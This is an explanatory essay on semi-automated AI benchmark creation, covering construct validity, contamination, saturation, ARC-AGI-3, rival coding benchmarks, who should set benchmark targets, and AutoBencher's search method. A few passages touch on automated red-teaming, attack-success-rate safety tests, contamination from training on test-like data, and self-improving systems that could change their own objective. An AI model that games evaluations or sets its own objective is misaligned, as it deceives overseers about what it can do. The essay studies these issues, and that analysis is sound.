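# Semi-automated benchmark discovery: models that propose evaluations, humans who set the target

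## What a benchmark is and which parts of making one a model can do

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems or track their progress. Benchmarks also influence the work they measure, since developers try to raise their scores and funders watch the results. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the AI of the day did no better than plain statistical methods, which helped cause a long shortage of funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet started the field's revival.

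For most of that history people wrote the tests, but language models can now write them too. In semi-automated benchmark discovery, models propose and build tests while people decide what the tests should measure.

### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems, is a simple example that shows all the parts of a benchmark. Its target, meaning the ability that people want to measure and usually to improve, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Each item is a short word problem with a reference answer. An item might be "A baker fills four trays with twelve rolls each and sells thirty rolls. How many are left?", with the reference answer 18. The scoring rule is exact match, so the test-taker (the model or agent under evaluation) earns a point for "18" and nothing for any other number, even if its working is sound. The aggregate score is the share of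 items the test-taker gets right.

That score is a proxy, a computable quantity that stands in for the target. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a capability cannot be measured directly the way a person's height can. Every benchmark score is therefore indirect evidence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives an example of how it fails. The AIME, an American school competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore predicts little about its work with large numbers, where language models have struggled. One way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same ability agree with one another more than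 with tests of other abilities. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence of construct validity.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it. Once developers train models to raise a benchmark score, the score can keep rising after the ability it used to track has stopped improving.

### The six steps and who takes them

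Making a benchmark involves setting the target, proposing topics, writing items, checking them, scoring answers, and revising the benchmark based on the scores. Revision leads back to an earlier step. The table shows who does the work under three arrangements.

| Step | Manual | Semi-automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the target | People | People | A model, working from a general instruction |
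| Propose topics | People | A model, within limits that people set | A model |
| Write items | People | A model, often with documents or tools that supply the answers | A model |
| Check items | People, with trial runs | Programs and models filter; people inspect a sample | Programs and other models |
| Score answers | An exact-match program or human graders | A program or a model; people check the model's grades | A program or a model |
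| Revise | People | Models suggest changes; people decide on the target and on retirement | Models, from the scores |

The proposer is the model that suggests topics, scenarios or items. The judge is a model that grades answers when no exact check exists, for example when the question is whether a piece of medical advice was careful. A judge makes mistakes, and its grading may shift when its developer updates it, so people need to check it against an anchor, which is a held-out set of examples with trusted answers. Bean and colleagues used something close to an anchor in their own review, where they had a small language model screen 2,189 articles for relevance and compared its decisions with human labels on a sample of 50. The model reached an F1 score of 84% (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses), and the reviewers then went through the remaining 522 articles by hand.

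Real benchmarks combine entries from different columns. In the same review, which covers conference papers up to 2024, 43.3% of benchmarks contained items their authors wrote by hand and 31.2% contained items a language model generated. A model judge did at least part of the scoring in 17.1% of benchmarks and all of it in 3.1%.

ARC-AGI-3 was made mostly by hand. It consists of 135 small turn-based games in which an agent sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines the target as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. The foundation hired game developers, who wrote a concept for each game, had colleagues review it and built a prototype. Programs then played at random for up to a million steps to catch crashes and games that could be won by luck. The foundation required that a random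 player solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on first sight. Failed games went back to their developers, who watched replays to see where players had got stuck.

Scoring needs no judge. If a typical successful tester finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with the ratio capped at 1.15. An agent that needs 20 actions where the tester needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more than earlier ones.

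### Cost, contamination and saturation

People want models to take over more of this work partly because it is expensive. The foundation recorded 486 testers and 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games, and paid each tester $115 to $140 a session plus $5 for every game solved. At one session each, the fixed fees alone come to at least about $56,000, before any developer's salary. Other teams spend millions of dollars on tests that mostly stay useful for only months, according to the host of a podcast interview from Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that cheap benchmarks made of text-only, easily graded problems that experts can do in a few hours no longer work, and that their replacements take more time and money.

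How much models help is uncertain. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch, told the podcast that AI roughly doubled the speed of the work, but he called this a guess of a kind that people tend to get wrong. His colleague Greg Burnham said that the hard part of building a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems with checkable solutions was coming up with the problems, and that models were not good at finding suitable ones. The ARC developers also found that inventing a game was often harder than programming it. This evidence suggests that models save the most labour in writing, checking and scoring, and less in proposing topics, which is a problem for automating discovery. However, both reports describe the models available at the time, and models have improved quickly.

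Contamination is the leakage of test items into training data, which lets a model recall answers it should have had to work out. It can happen because public test items spread across the web, and developers train on web data. The ARC Prize Foundation found evidence of contamination when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark. The prompt presented the puzzles as grids of integers and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model translated the integers into ARC's colours in its reasoning. This strongly suggests that ARC data was well represented in its training.

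Hiding the test items protects against copying, but much less against a subtler form of leakage that the foundation also describes. A developer asks a model to generate puzzles in the style of the benchmark and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the generated puzzles cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that a hidden item is hardly new. The foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, by design or by accident. It therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different in kind from the public ones, as well as secret. Automated test-writing has the same problem, because a proposer that can produce new items for an evaluator can also produce practice material for a developer.

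The third pressure is saturation, which happens when the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of the four frontier models on the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on that setup in November, according to an ARC Prize result quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores also rose on the previous benchmark in the series, from 3.0% for the best models in May 2025 (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) to 91.25% for the winner of the December 2026 competition (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

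These numbers depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries its actions back. The standard harness lets a model keep the notes it chooses. With another harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Still, a tripling is much smaller than the rise of more than a hundredfold in six months, and strong results have also come from outside the big laboratories. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built for the competition around an open model, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard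 while running offline on a single graphics card.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They divided the score gap between the first and fifth models on each leaderboard by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio *R*. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), approaches 1 when the top five models' scores are statistically hard to distinguish and falls towards 0 when they are clearly apart. The uncertainty depends on the number of items *n*, but they used √*n* in place of *n* so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results.

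Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, and the top model scores 95% and the fifth 93%. The uncertainty of the gap is then about 7.5 points, *R* is 0.27 and the index is 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The classes depend heavily on using the square root of *n*, though. With the full *n*, the benchmark in this example would get an index of 0.24 and count as low. In the paper's own data, that change left only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same class but hardly altered the ranking from most to least saturated. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29.

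Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index gives a lower value when more items reduce uncertainty. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

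In their most discussed finding, Akhtar and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on hidden test data alone. This advice fits the ARC experience. However, the statistical support for the finding is thin, because the sample held 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The finding does not show that hiding test items is useless, especially against plain copying.

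### Early history

Tests that are updated as models improve predate the current generation of language models. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) built one for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers received a passage and one of these three labels, then tried to write a statement that fit the label but fooled a current model. They saw the model's prediction after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other workers checked every statement that fooled the model, and the researchers discarded those on which the checkers could not agree. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the collected data and repeated the process, completing three rounds in all.

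The rounds got harder for the people. Between the first and the second, the share of statements that were confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% to 8.1%, and the average time to obtain one rose from about 200 to 355 seconds. Training on the earlier rounds also made models better at the later ones. So the procedure worked, but it took more human labour as the model got stronger. Dynabench, which Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, turned this kind of collection into an ongoing online platform. Akhtar and colleagues cite it as an example of a design that resists saturation because its test data keep changing.

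In 2022, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions meant to draw harmful replies from a chatbot, and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Later that year, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, they had models write whole sets of test questions about behaviours that the researchers chose and described, and had people check the quality. From about 2024, systems such as AutoBencher began to search for whole benchmarks rather than single items. In these systems, a proposer tries many topics and keeps those whose test sets best meet objectives that people set in advance.

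## Setting the target: the argument that a benchmark contains a goal

When people set the search objectives for a system such as AutoBencher, they also decide what will count as a better model. AutoBencher's users, for example, state in advance which topics are important enough to test. The argument for leaving such decisions to people has five steps.

1. Anyone who makes a benchmark has to choose tasks, a rule for scoring them and weights for combining the scores.
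2. Data on how models perform cannot settle those choices.
3. Developers work to raise the resulting score, so the choices steer what they build.
4. Whoever makes the choices therefore sets a goal for AI development.
5. People should keep that role.

The first four steps describe how benchmarks work, and evidence can count for or against them. The argument makes its own value judgement in the fifth step, which moves from who sets the goal to who ought to set it. That move needs an extra premise, that people should decide what AI is for. Someone who expects a sufficiently capable machine to choose better goals than people can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth.

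### What performance data can settle

Making a benchmark involves choices. GSM8K's scoring, for example, could have included half marks for sound working or double weight for longer problems. Either change could put a different model on top, and no one could tell from the models' answers which version was right.

Such records are still informative. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes how scores can show whether several benchmarks share an ability, using what statisticians call a latent factor model. In its simplest form, a model's score on benchmark *j* is

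*x*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ*η* + *ε*ⱼ

where *η* is the unseen ability, *b*ⱼ is how strongly that benchmark reflects it, and *ε*ⱼ is everything else, from random noise to quirks of the answer format. Suppose that four mathematics benchmarks have high values of *b* and a fifth has a value near zero. The fifth then measures something else, whatever its title. Performance data can therefore refute a claim about what a test measures. But the same calculation would work just as well on five tests of flattery. It can identify a shared ability without giving anyone a reason to want more of it.

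A harder case comes from training, where developers sometimes do compute a weight from performance data. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company, which sells a coding agent called Devin, trained a new model with the reward

*R* = *S* − *λC*

where *S* is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 if it does not, *C* is the cost of the run, and *λ* sets how much cost matters. Cognition used a different *λ* for each level of effort and tuned it to the slope of the starting model's trade-off between cost and success. If another dollar buys two percentage points of success at some level, a matching *λ* is 0.02, and a successful run that costs $5 earns 0.90. Here the data really do supply the number. They can do so only because Cognition had already decided to improve success per dollar and to preserve the shape of the trade-off. A hospital that needed one critical program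 to work might want *λ* close to zero.

Judging a benchmark by outside evidence also requires a goal. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which models with high scores on coding benchmarks often wrote changes that a project's maintainers would not accept. This counts against the benchmarks if the goal is code that maintainers will accept, but passing the tests may be enough for someone who needs a script to run once. Outcome data can settle the weights once people have chosen the outcome, which is another way of setting the target.

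Researchers who study benchmarks from outside computer science have reached a similar view. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and concluded that no benchmark is neutral. They take their definition of a benchmark from Raji and colleagues' *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), and cite Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) among scholars who raise ethical concerns about what to measure, by which standards and with what effects. The review cannot show how common each problem is, because they started from the Raji paper, followed citations outwards and kept only works mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. The claim about neutrality does not depend on how common the problems are, because it rests on what a benchmark is.

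### Two coding benchmarks with different leaders

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much can depend on these choices. The startup Datacurve released DeepSWE in late May, and Cognition released FrontierCode on 8 June. Both test agents on changes to real open-source software, but they ranked the same two leading models in opposite orders.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks across 91 repositories, according to Epoch AI. People wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model could not have seen them in the projects' public history. A hand-written program checks what the agent's software does, regardless of how the agent wrote it. The headline score is the share of attempts that pass.

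FrontierCode's target is mergeability, meaning whether a project's maintainer would accept a change into the code. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for 36 repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainer sets each criterion's weight and decides whether it is a blocker, meaning that failing it is serious enough to stop a merge. An agent that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

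In one of the published FrontierCode tasks, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new helper function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the helper and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed where the helper sends its output, the warning would split in two. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scores zero. A grader that checked only the program's current behaviour would pass it.

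The table gives results for models tested on both DeepSWE and FrontierCode. In the first two rows, the DeepSWE figures come from *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, and the FrontierCode figures come from Lu and colleagues. Cognition reported the other three rows in September.

| Model | Versions | FrontierCode | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Diamond (50 hardest tasks); DeepSWE at mid-2026 | 13.4% | 58% |
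| GPT-5.5 | as above | 6.3% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 Main (100 hardest tasks); DeepSWE 1.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | as above | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | as above | 53.3% | 74.1% |

Suppose a buyer averages the two September scores into one number, giving FrontierCode a weight of *w* and DeepSWE the rest. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.4 points on FrontierCode and trails it by 5.3 on DeepSWE, so it has the higher average only if *w* is above 5.3/8.7, or about 61%. The buyer can't determine whether 50% or 70% is the right weight by testing the two models further, because that depends on how much the buyer cares about code that other people will have to maintain.

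GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, leads in both columns, so it wins under any weights. The weights affect the order of two models only when each leads in one column. The choice of tests can still change which model wins. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding benchmark that Cognition reported, Cognition's own SWE-2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 92.8% to 89.9%.

Both companies guard against memorisation, so unmemorised tasks on one side and mergeable code on the other don't fully explain the reversal. Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that runs flagged for looking up solutions online get zero. But Datacurve put its tasks on GitHub, which exposes them to future contamination.

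The benchmarks also differ in ways unrelated to their aims. DeepSWE runs every model in the same simple harness, while the FrontierCode results come from several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve acknowledges that the DeepSWE harness may keep models from performing their best because it lacks the editing tools each model family trained with.

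Some evidence suggests that the models' habits matter too. Datacurve's analysis of DeepSWE runs found that Claude models missed stated requirements more often than any other family, typically by doing one of two parallel jobs and omitting the other, while GPT-5.5 missed the fewest. FrontierCode's prompts are deliberately short, so the agent must infer what the maintainer wants. DeepSWE may therefore give more credit for following instructions exactly, and FrontierCode for inferring unstated wishes. But Datacurve's analysis covered roughly 90 runs per model, and a language model assigned the verdicts. Grading the same patches under both benchmarks' rules would be a cleaner test because it would hold the tasks and the harness constant.

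Cognition has since changed its own definition of good code. *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more blocking criteria, many of which concern thoroughness. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in one part of the program should now also fix the same bug in a neighbouring part. Claude Opus 5.5 kept first place, though its score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to sixth among the eight models compared. The new version also has larger tasks from more repositories, so these drops do not measure the effect of the new criteria alone. Still, the same company produced a noticeably different ranking within months while pursuing the same broad aim of mergeability.

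### How scores come to steer development

A benchmark sets a goal only if developers care about the score, as they plainly do for the best-known tests. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, gives a model a real bug report or request from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on the proposed fix. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark became a standard metric in frontier model releases. It also says that tracking such coding abilities is part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

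Buyers look at the same numbers. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. A developer therefore has several reasons besides scientific interest to raise a score.

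Developers, however, pursue the proxy rather than the target. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it reported that some tests rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the task never mentioned, and that others checked for behaviour the task description left out. A model could gain points on such items by having seen the original fix, which doesn't help users with new bugs. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of the tasks in its public portion were broken. Scores on that portion had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

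This history is strong evidence that scores attract effort and money, but weaker evidence that a different benchmark would have led to different models. General progress would have raised SWE-Bench Pro scores somewhat anyway, and memorisation probably contributed. Developers also respond to paying users and to private tests. OpenAI, for instance, announced GPT-5.5 with a score on an internal software benchmark whose contents it did not disclose. If the most influential tests become private, the argument still applies, but outsiders can no longer see which goals developers have set.

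A benchmark that measures a harmful ability also contains a goal, but the goal is a low score. In a test of how often a model deceives its users, for example, someone still has to decide what counts as deception and how much weight to give a harmless fib relative to a harmful lie.

Choosing a good target may also be a scarcer skill than reaching one. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than anyone knows how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If that is right, a model that could propose good targets would be very valuable, and developers would feel some pressure to let it choose them.

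### Weston and Foerster on defining goals jointly

In December 2025, two researchers at Meta proposed that people and AI systems share this work. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should build systems that are good at doing AI research with people, which they call co-improvement, instead of trying to build AI that improves itself without human involvement.

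A table in the paper lists the research activities that people and AI would share. Under problem identification, they "jointly define goals", look for current failures and propose unexplored directions. Under benchmark creation, they define what a good benchmark for the problem would require, then build it, analyse the results and refine it. The table also includes the values and constitutions of AI systems. A constitution is a written set of principles that a developer trains a model to follow.

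The most relevant reason here is goal misspecification. An AI system that improves itself without people may work towards a version of "solving AI" that ignores human needs, and each round of improvement would then make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Involving people in every round gives them more chances to notice. Weston and Foerster's survey, which sorts existing methods by what the system can change, helps show where this danger begins. A model that writes its own practice tasks changes its training data and parameters but not its objective, whereas a model that grades itself can change the objective too. Designs such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which replace the evaluator as the system improves, make it even more important to know who controls the objective.

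Weston and Foerster's position paper contains no experiments. Its claim that co-improvement would be both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement is a forecast. The closest thing to evidence for it is the observation that skills improve more when developers target them, as happened with coding. Weston and Foerster conclude from this that developers should create benchmarks for research collaboration and then train models to do well on them. Their plan therefore assumes that benchmarks steer development.

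If people and models define goals jointly, people also have less than the sole control that the argument's last step requires. Suppose a model proposes rating research assistants by how many papers they finish, but a researcher prefers to rate them by how many errors they catch. The table has no rule for whose choice prevails. In a sense, a researcher who approves every draft the model produces is also defining goals jointly, and so is one who rejects them all. Elsewhere in the paper, Weston and Foerster say that people should always be a necessary part of decision-making, which suggests at least a veto, though they do not specify one.

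Weston and Foerster also give two kinds of reason for keeping people involved. The first is that AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. This reason rests on human skill, so it will weaken if AI outpaces people in more and more respects, as they expect. The second is a concern about human needs. It does not depend on skill in the same way, because a very capable system could still pursue a goal that its makers described badly. But it assumes that human needs should come first, which no benchmark result could settle. Weston and Foerster quote a writer who seems to doubt this assumption, and who expects AI to colonise the galaxy without much of a role for humans and thinks "that's ok".

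### The objection that models could predict preferences

People are often bad at saying what they want, and committees can be worse. A model trained on millions of conversations might predict which of two answers users will prefer more accurately than a panel of experts. One objection is that the panel would then add only error, so the model should choose the target.

Better prediction would be useful, but it leaves much of the choice open. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 60% of users want short answers and 40% want thorough ones. A benchmark could reward brevity because most users prefer it, reward answers that both groups find acceptable, or report a separate score for each group. The prediction is equally accurate in all three cases. Someone must also decide whether to predict what users click on today or what they would endorse after a month of relying on the answers, since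 the two can differ.

Measuring accuracy also requires a standard. To test how well a model predicts merge decisions, researchers would compare its predictions with maintainers' decisions and mark the model wrong where they differed. Using such a model to draft FrontierCode criteria could save the maintainers many hours, but what maintainers accept would still determine whether the criteria were right. People also revise their criteria as they see more outputs, so a prediction of their first answer may be out of date by the time a benchmark uses it.

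The objection does succeed against experts who claim to know what users want without asking them. A panel of these experts could use a model's predictions to find where its draft differs from what users want. The panel would then have to change the draft or explain why it should stand, and either is better than not knowing about the difference.

### The record of human-made benchmarks

Another objection is that people have had this job for decades and have often done it badly. The best evidence comes from the review by Bean and colleagues. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles, from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, for terms related to benchmarks and language models. After the screening described earlier, 29 experts examined the remaining articles using a shared list of questions about what each benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks,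 its scoring and the conclusions its makers drew.

Almost all of the 445 articles in the review had a weakness in at least one area. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, all the items came from whatever data were easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers usually could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

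These figures are somewhat uncertain, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. One expert did the main reading of each article, and a second checked how the answers fitted a simplified set of options. When the team repeated the review for 46 articles, the mean agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without presenting them at a conference, including some of the most influential ones.

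Most of the faults come from turning a target into a test. Better sampling of items and proper statistics would fix several of them, and models could help with both. That is a reason to automate more of the later steps, such as writing and checking items, but not to think that models would set better targets. The review does not compare benchmarks whose targets were set by humans with those whose targets were set by models, and models wrote some of the items in many of the benchmarks it covers.

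The contested definitions support the argument. If experts disagree about what harmlessness is, a model that supplies a definition has taken a side. Even if its definition is clearer than any a committee would write, people who disagree still have grounds to object. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to state which definition of a contested term they use and what it excludes. This makes the choice visible, but the record gives little assurance that a choice will be good just because people made it.

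### Whose goals count

Saying that people should set the target also hides that people want different things. On FrontierCode, the maintainer of each repository decides what a good change looks like. Maintainers have to work with the code for years, so they have good reason to insist on tidy conventions. Someone waiting for a bug fix may care much more about speed. Both are human goals, and the benchmark gives priority to the maintainer's.

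Companies that make benchmarks have interests as well. Cognition opened its SWE-2 announcement with the model's score on its own benchmark, FrontierCode. VentureBeat points out that Datacurve is a startup with commercial interests, and that Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, sells evaluation services to the laboratories whose models it ranks. These interests do not prove bias. Cognition's revision of FrontierCode moved its own model down three places in the ranking, which a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to do. But readers could judge the revision's effect only because Cognition published results for both versions.

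Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that records what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume and what the makers did about leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of items. This would expose many measurement errors. It would reveal less about whose priorities a benchmark reflects, because a test can be free of errors and still serve a narrow group, so readers also need to know who chose the target and the weights. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark makers describe who their human raters were and check whether groups of them differ, since ideas of harm and bias vary between cultures. An average score can hide such differences, for example when half the raters find a joke harmless and the other half find it cruel.

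A benchmark can contain a goal that nobody consciously chose. Most tests measure a model working alone, and many compare it with a person working alone. ARC-AGI-3 does both, with a human baseline for every level. Critics argue that tests like these push developers towards systems that replace people, because they give no credit for explaining work or helping someone learn. In DeepSWE and FrontierCode, the agent works autonomously and has nobody to consult. In presenting FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition describes the ideal agent as one that works from an informal request without repeated corrections or clarifications. Many users would agree, but an agent that asked one good question before starting could be better to work with, and this kind of test gives no credit for asking.

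There are practical reasons to test models alone. Recruiting people to work with them costs money, and the results vary with each person's skill. Some products, such as driverless cars, have to be safe without help. Researchers can also learn from solo tests what a model could do unsupervised, which matters for safety. The criticism is best read as a case for adding tests of human-AI teams, as Weston and Foerster propose for research. Such a test would need a person, or a model standing in for one, to answer the agent's questions. Its makers would also have to decide how many points to deduct for each minute of that person's time.

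## Searching for tests that meet a declared objective

Once people have chosen a target, they still need topics and items that test it well, and there are far more candidates than anyone could try by hand. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice as an optimisation problem. The user declares which properties a good test should have and gives each one a formula, and a language model searches for the topic whose test scores highest. Later systems keep this division of labour but change the search space and the objective.

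### The objective

Let *c* be a short description of a possible test, such as "important events in World War II", and let *v* be the list of accuracies that a pool of models reaches on questions written to fit it. Li and colleagues used a pool of 17 models, from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo down to small open models. They defined four properties:

- Salience is 1 if *c* belongs to a set *S* of topics that the user considers important, and 0 if it does not.
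- Difficulty is 1 − max(*v*), the error rate of the best model in the pool.
- Separability is mean(|*v* − mean(*v*)|), the average distance between a model's accuracy and the pool's average.
- Novelty is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those that a linear regression predicts from their results on existing benchmarks.

Suppose five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Difficulty is then 0.10 and separability 0.12. If older benchmarks predicted exactly this order, novelty would be 0. If they predicted that the weakest model would come first, followed by the other four in their actual order, the rank correlation would be 0 and novelty would be 1.

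The program looks for the description with the highest value of

*J* = novelty + *β*₁ × difficulty + *β*₂ × separability, for *c* in *S*

Li and colleagues set *β*₁ to 1 and *β*₂ to 10 so that the three terms would be similar in size. They included novelty because many benchmarks duplicate the results of others. Model rankings on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, had a rank correlation of 94% with those on earlier benchmarks. But high novelty is ambiguous. A ranking that older tests don't predict may reveal a real gap in a strong model, or it may come from questions so erratic that the order is due to chance.

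Safety tests have a simpler objective. The program maximises the attack success rate, the share of requests that models fail to refuse, while requiring that the requests be harmful.

### The search, round by round

In the main experiments GPT-4 was the proposer. A run in one domain, such as history, goes as follows.

1. The proposer suggests five descriptions.
2. A filter discards any that fall outside *S*.
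3. For each one left, the proposer writes 50 questions with reference answers.
4. A test-taker answers them, GPT-4 marks the answers, and the program adds the description and the accuracy to a log.
5. The proposer receives the log with a request for topics on which accuracy will be low, and suggests five more. The program runs eight rounds in all.
6. All 17 models take every surviving test, and the program picks the description with the highest *J*.
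7. The proposer writes a fresh set of 300 to 500 questions for the winning description.

The search runs for eight rounds of five proposals each, and roughly 20 of the 40 proposals reach the final ranking. Until then, the search optimizes only for difficulty. Measuring novelty and separability requires results from the whole pool, and running 17 models in every round would cost too much, so the log records the accuracies of a single test-taker. Li and colleagues ran separate searches with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B in that role. The final ranking therefore applies the full objective only to topics that the proposer found by looking for low accuracy in one fairly weak model.

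The log matters because GPT-4 tends to suggest famous topics, on which models do well. When Li and colleagues removed the log and only asked for salient, difficult and diverse topics, the difficulty of the resulting history test fell from 0.440 to 0.257. In science it fell from 0.475 to 0.144, well below the 0.4 they report for human-made science tests. They nevertheless describe this reduced version as better than the human-made tests on every measure.

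Measurements from 50 questions are noisy. Li and colleagues put the standard deviation at about 0.095 for novelty, 0.039 for difficulty and 0.022 for separability. Because separability has a weight of 10, its standard deviation corresponds to 0.22 points of *J*. Chance also inflates separability. If 17 models each had a true accuracy of 50% and erred independently, their scores on 50 questions would still show a separability of about 0.055. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so the effect is smaller in practice. The fresh set in the last step reduces the noise in the published scores, but it cannot undo the selection of a topic that scored well by chance.

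### Information that the test-taker lacks

A model that writes questions from memory may get the reference answers wrong. It also cannot reliably write questions beyond its ability, so its tests would be little use for measuring a stronger model. Li and colleagues address both problems by giving the question-writing model privileged information, which the test-taker does not receive.

For history, economics and science, the program retrieves relevant Wikipedia articles, and the proposer writes questions that the articles answer. For mathematics, the proposer writes each question and a short Python program that computes the answer. If the question asks for the derivative of cos(*x*), the code calls a symbolic algebra library, and its output, −sin(*x*), becomes the reference answer. The model being tested cannot use the library. For other languages, a translation system converts questions and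 answers from English, which rules out languages that the system translates badly. Safety tests need no outside source because the correct response to a harmful request is always to refuse.

Li and colleagues tested the value of this step by withholding the Wikipedia articles from the proposer when it wrote the economics test. The test's difficulty fell from 0.321 to zero because the best models answered every question correctly, and the median model scored 95%.

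Privileged information helps make the reference answer correct, but it does not ensure that a question fits its description. The paper gives two sample questions for the topic "probability of two dependent events", and both involve independent events. One asks for the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then getting tails on a coin. The reference answer, about 0.083, is correct, but a model could reach it without knowing anything about dependent events.

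### What the searches produced

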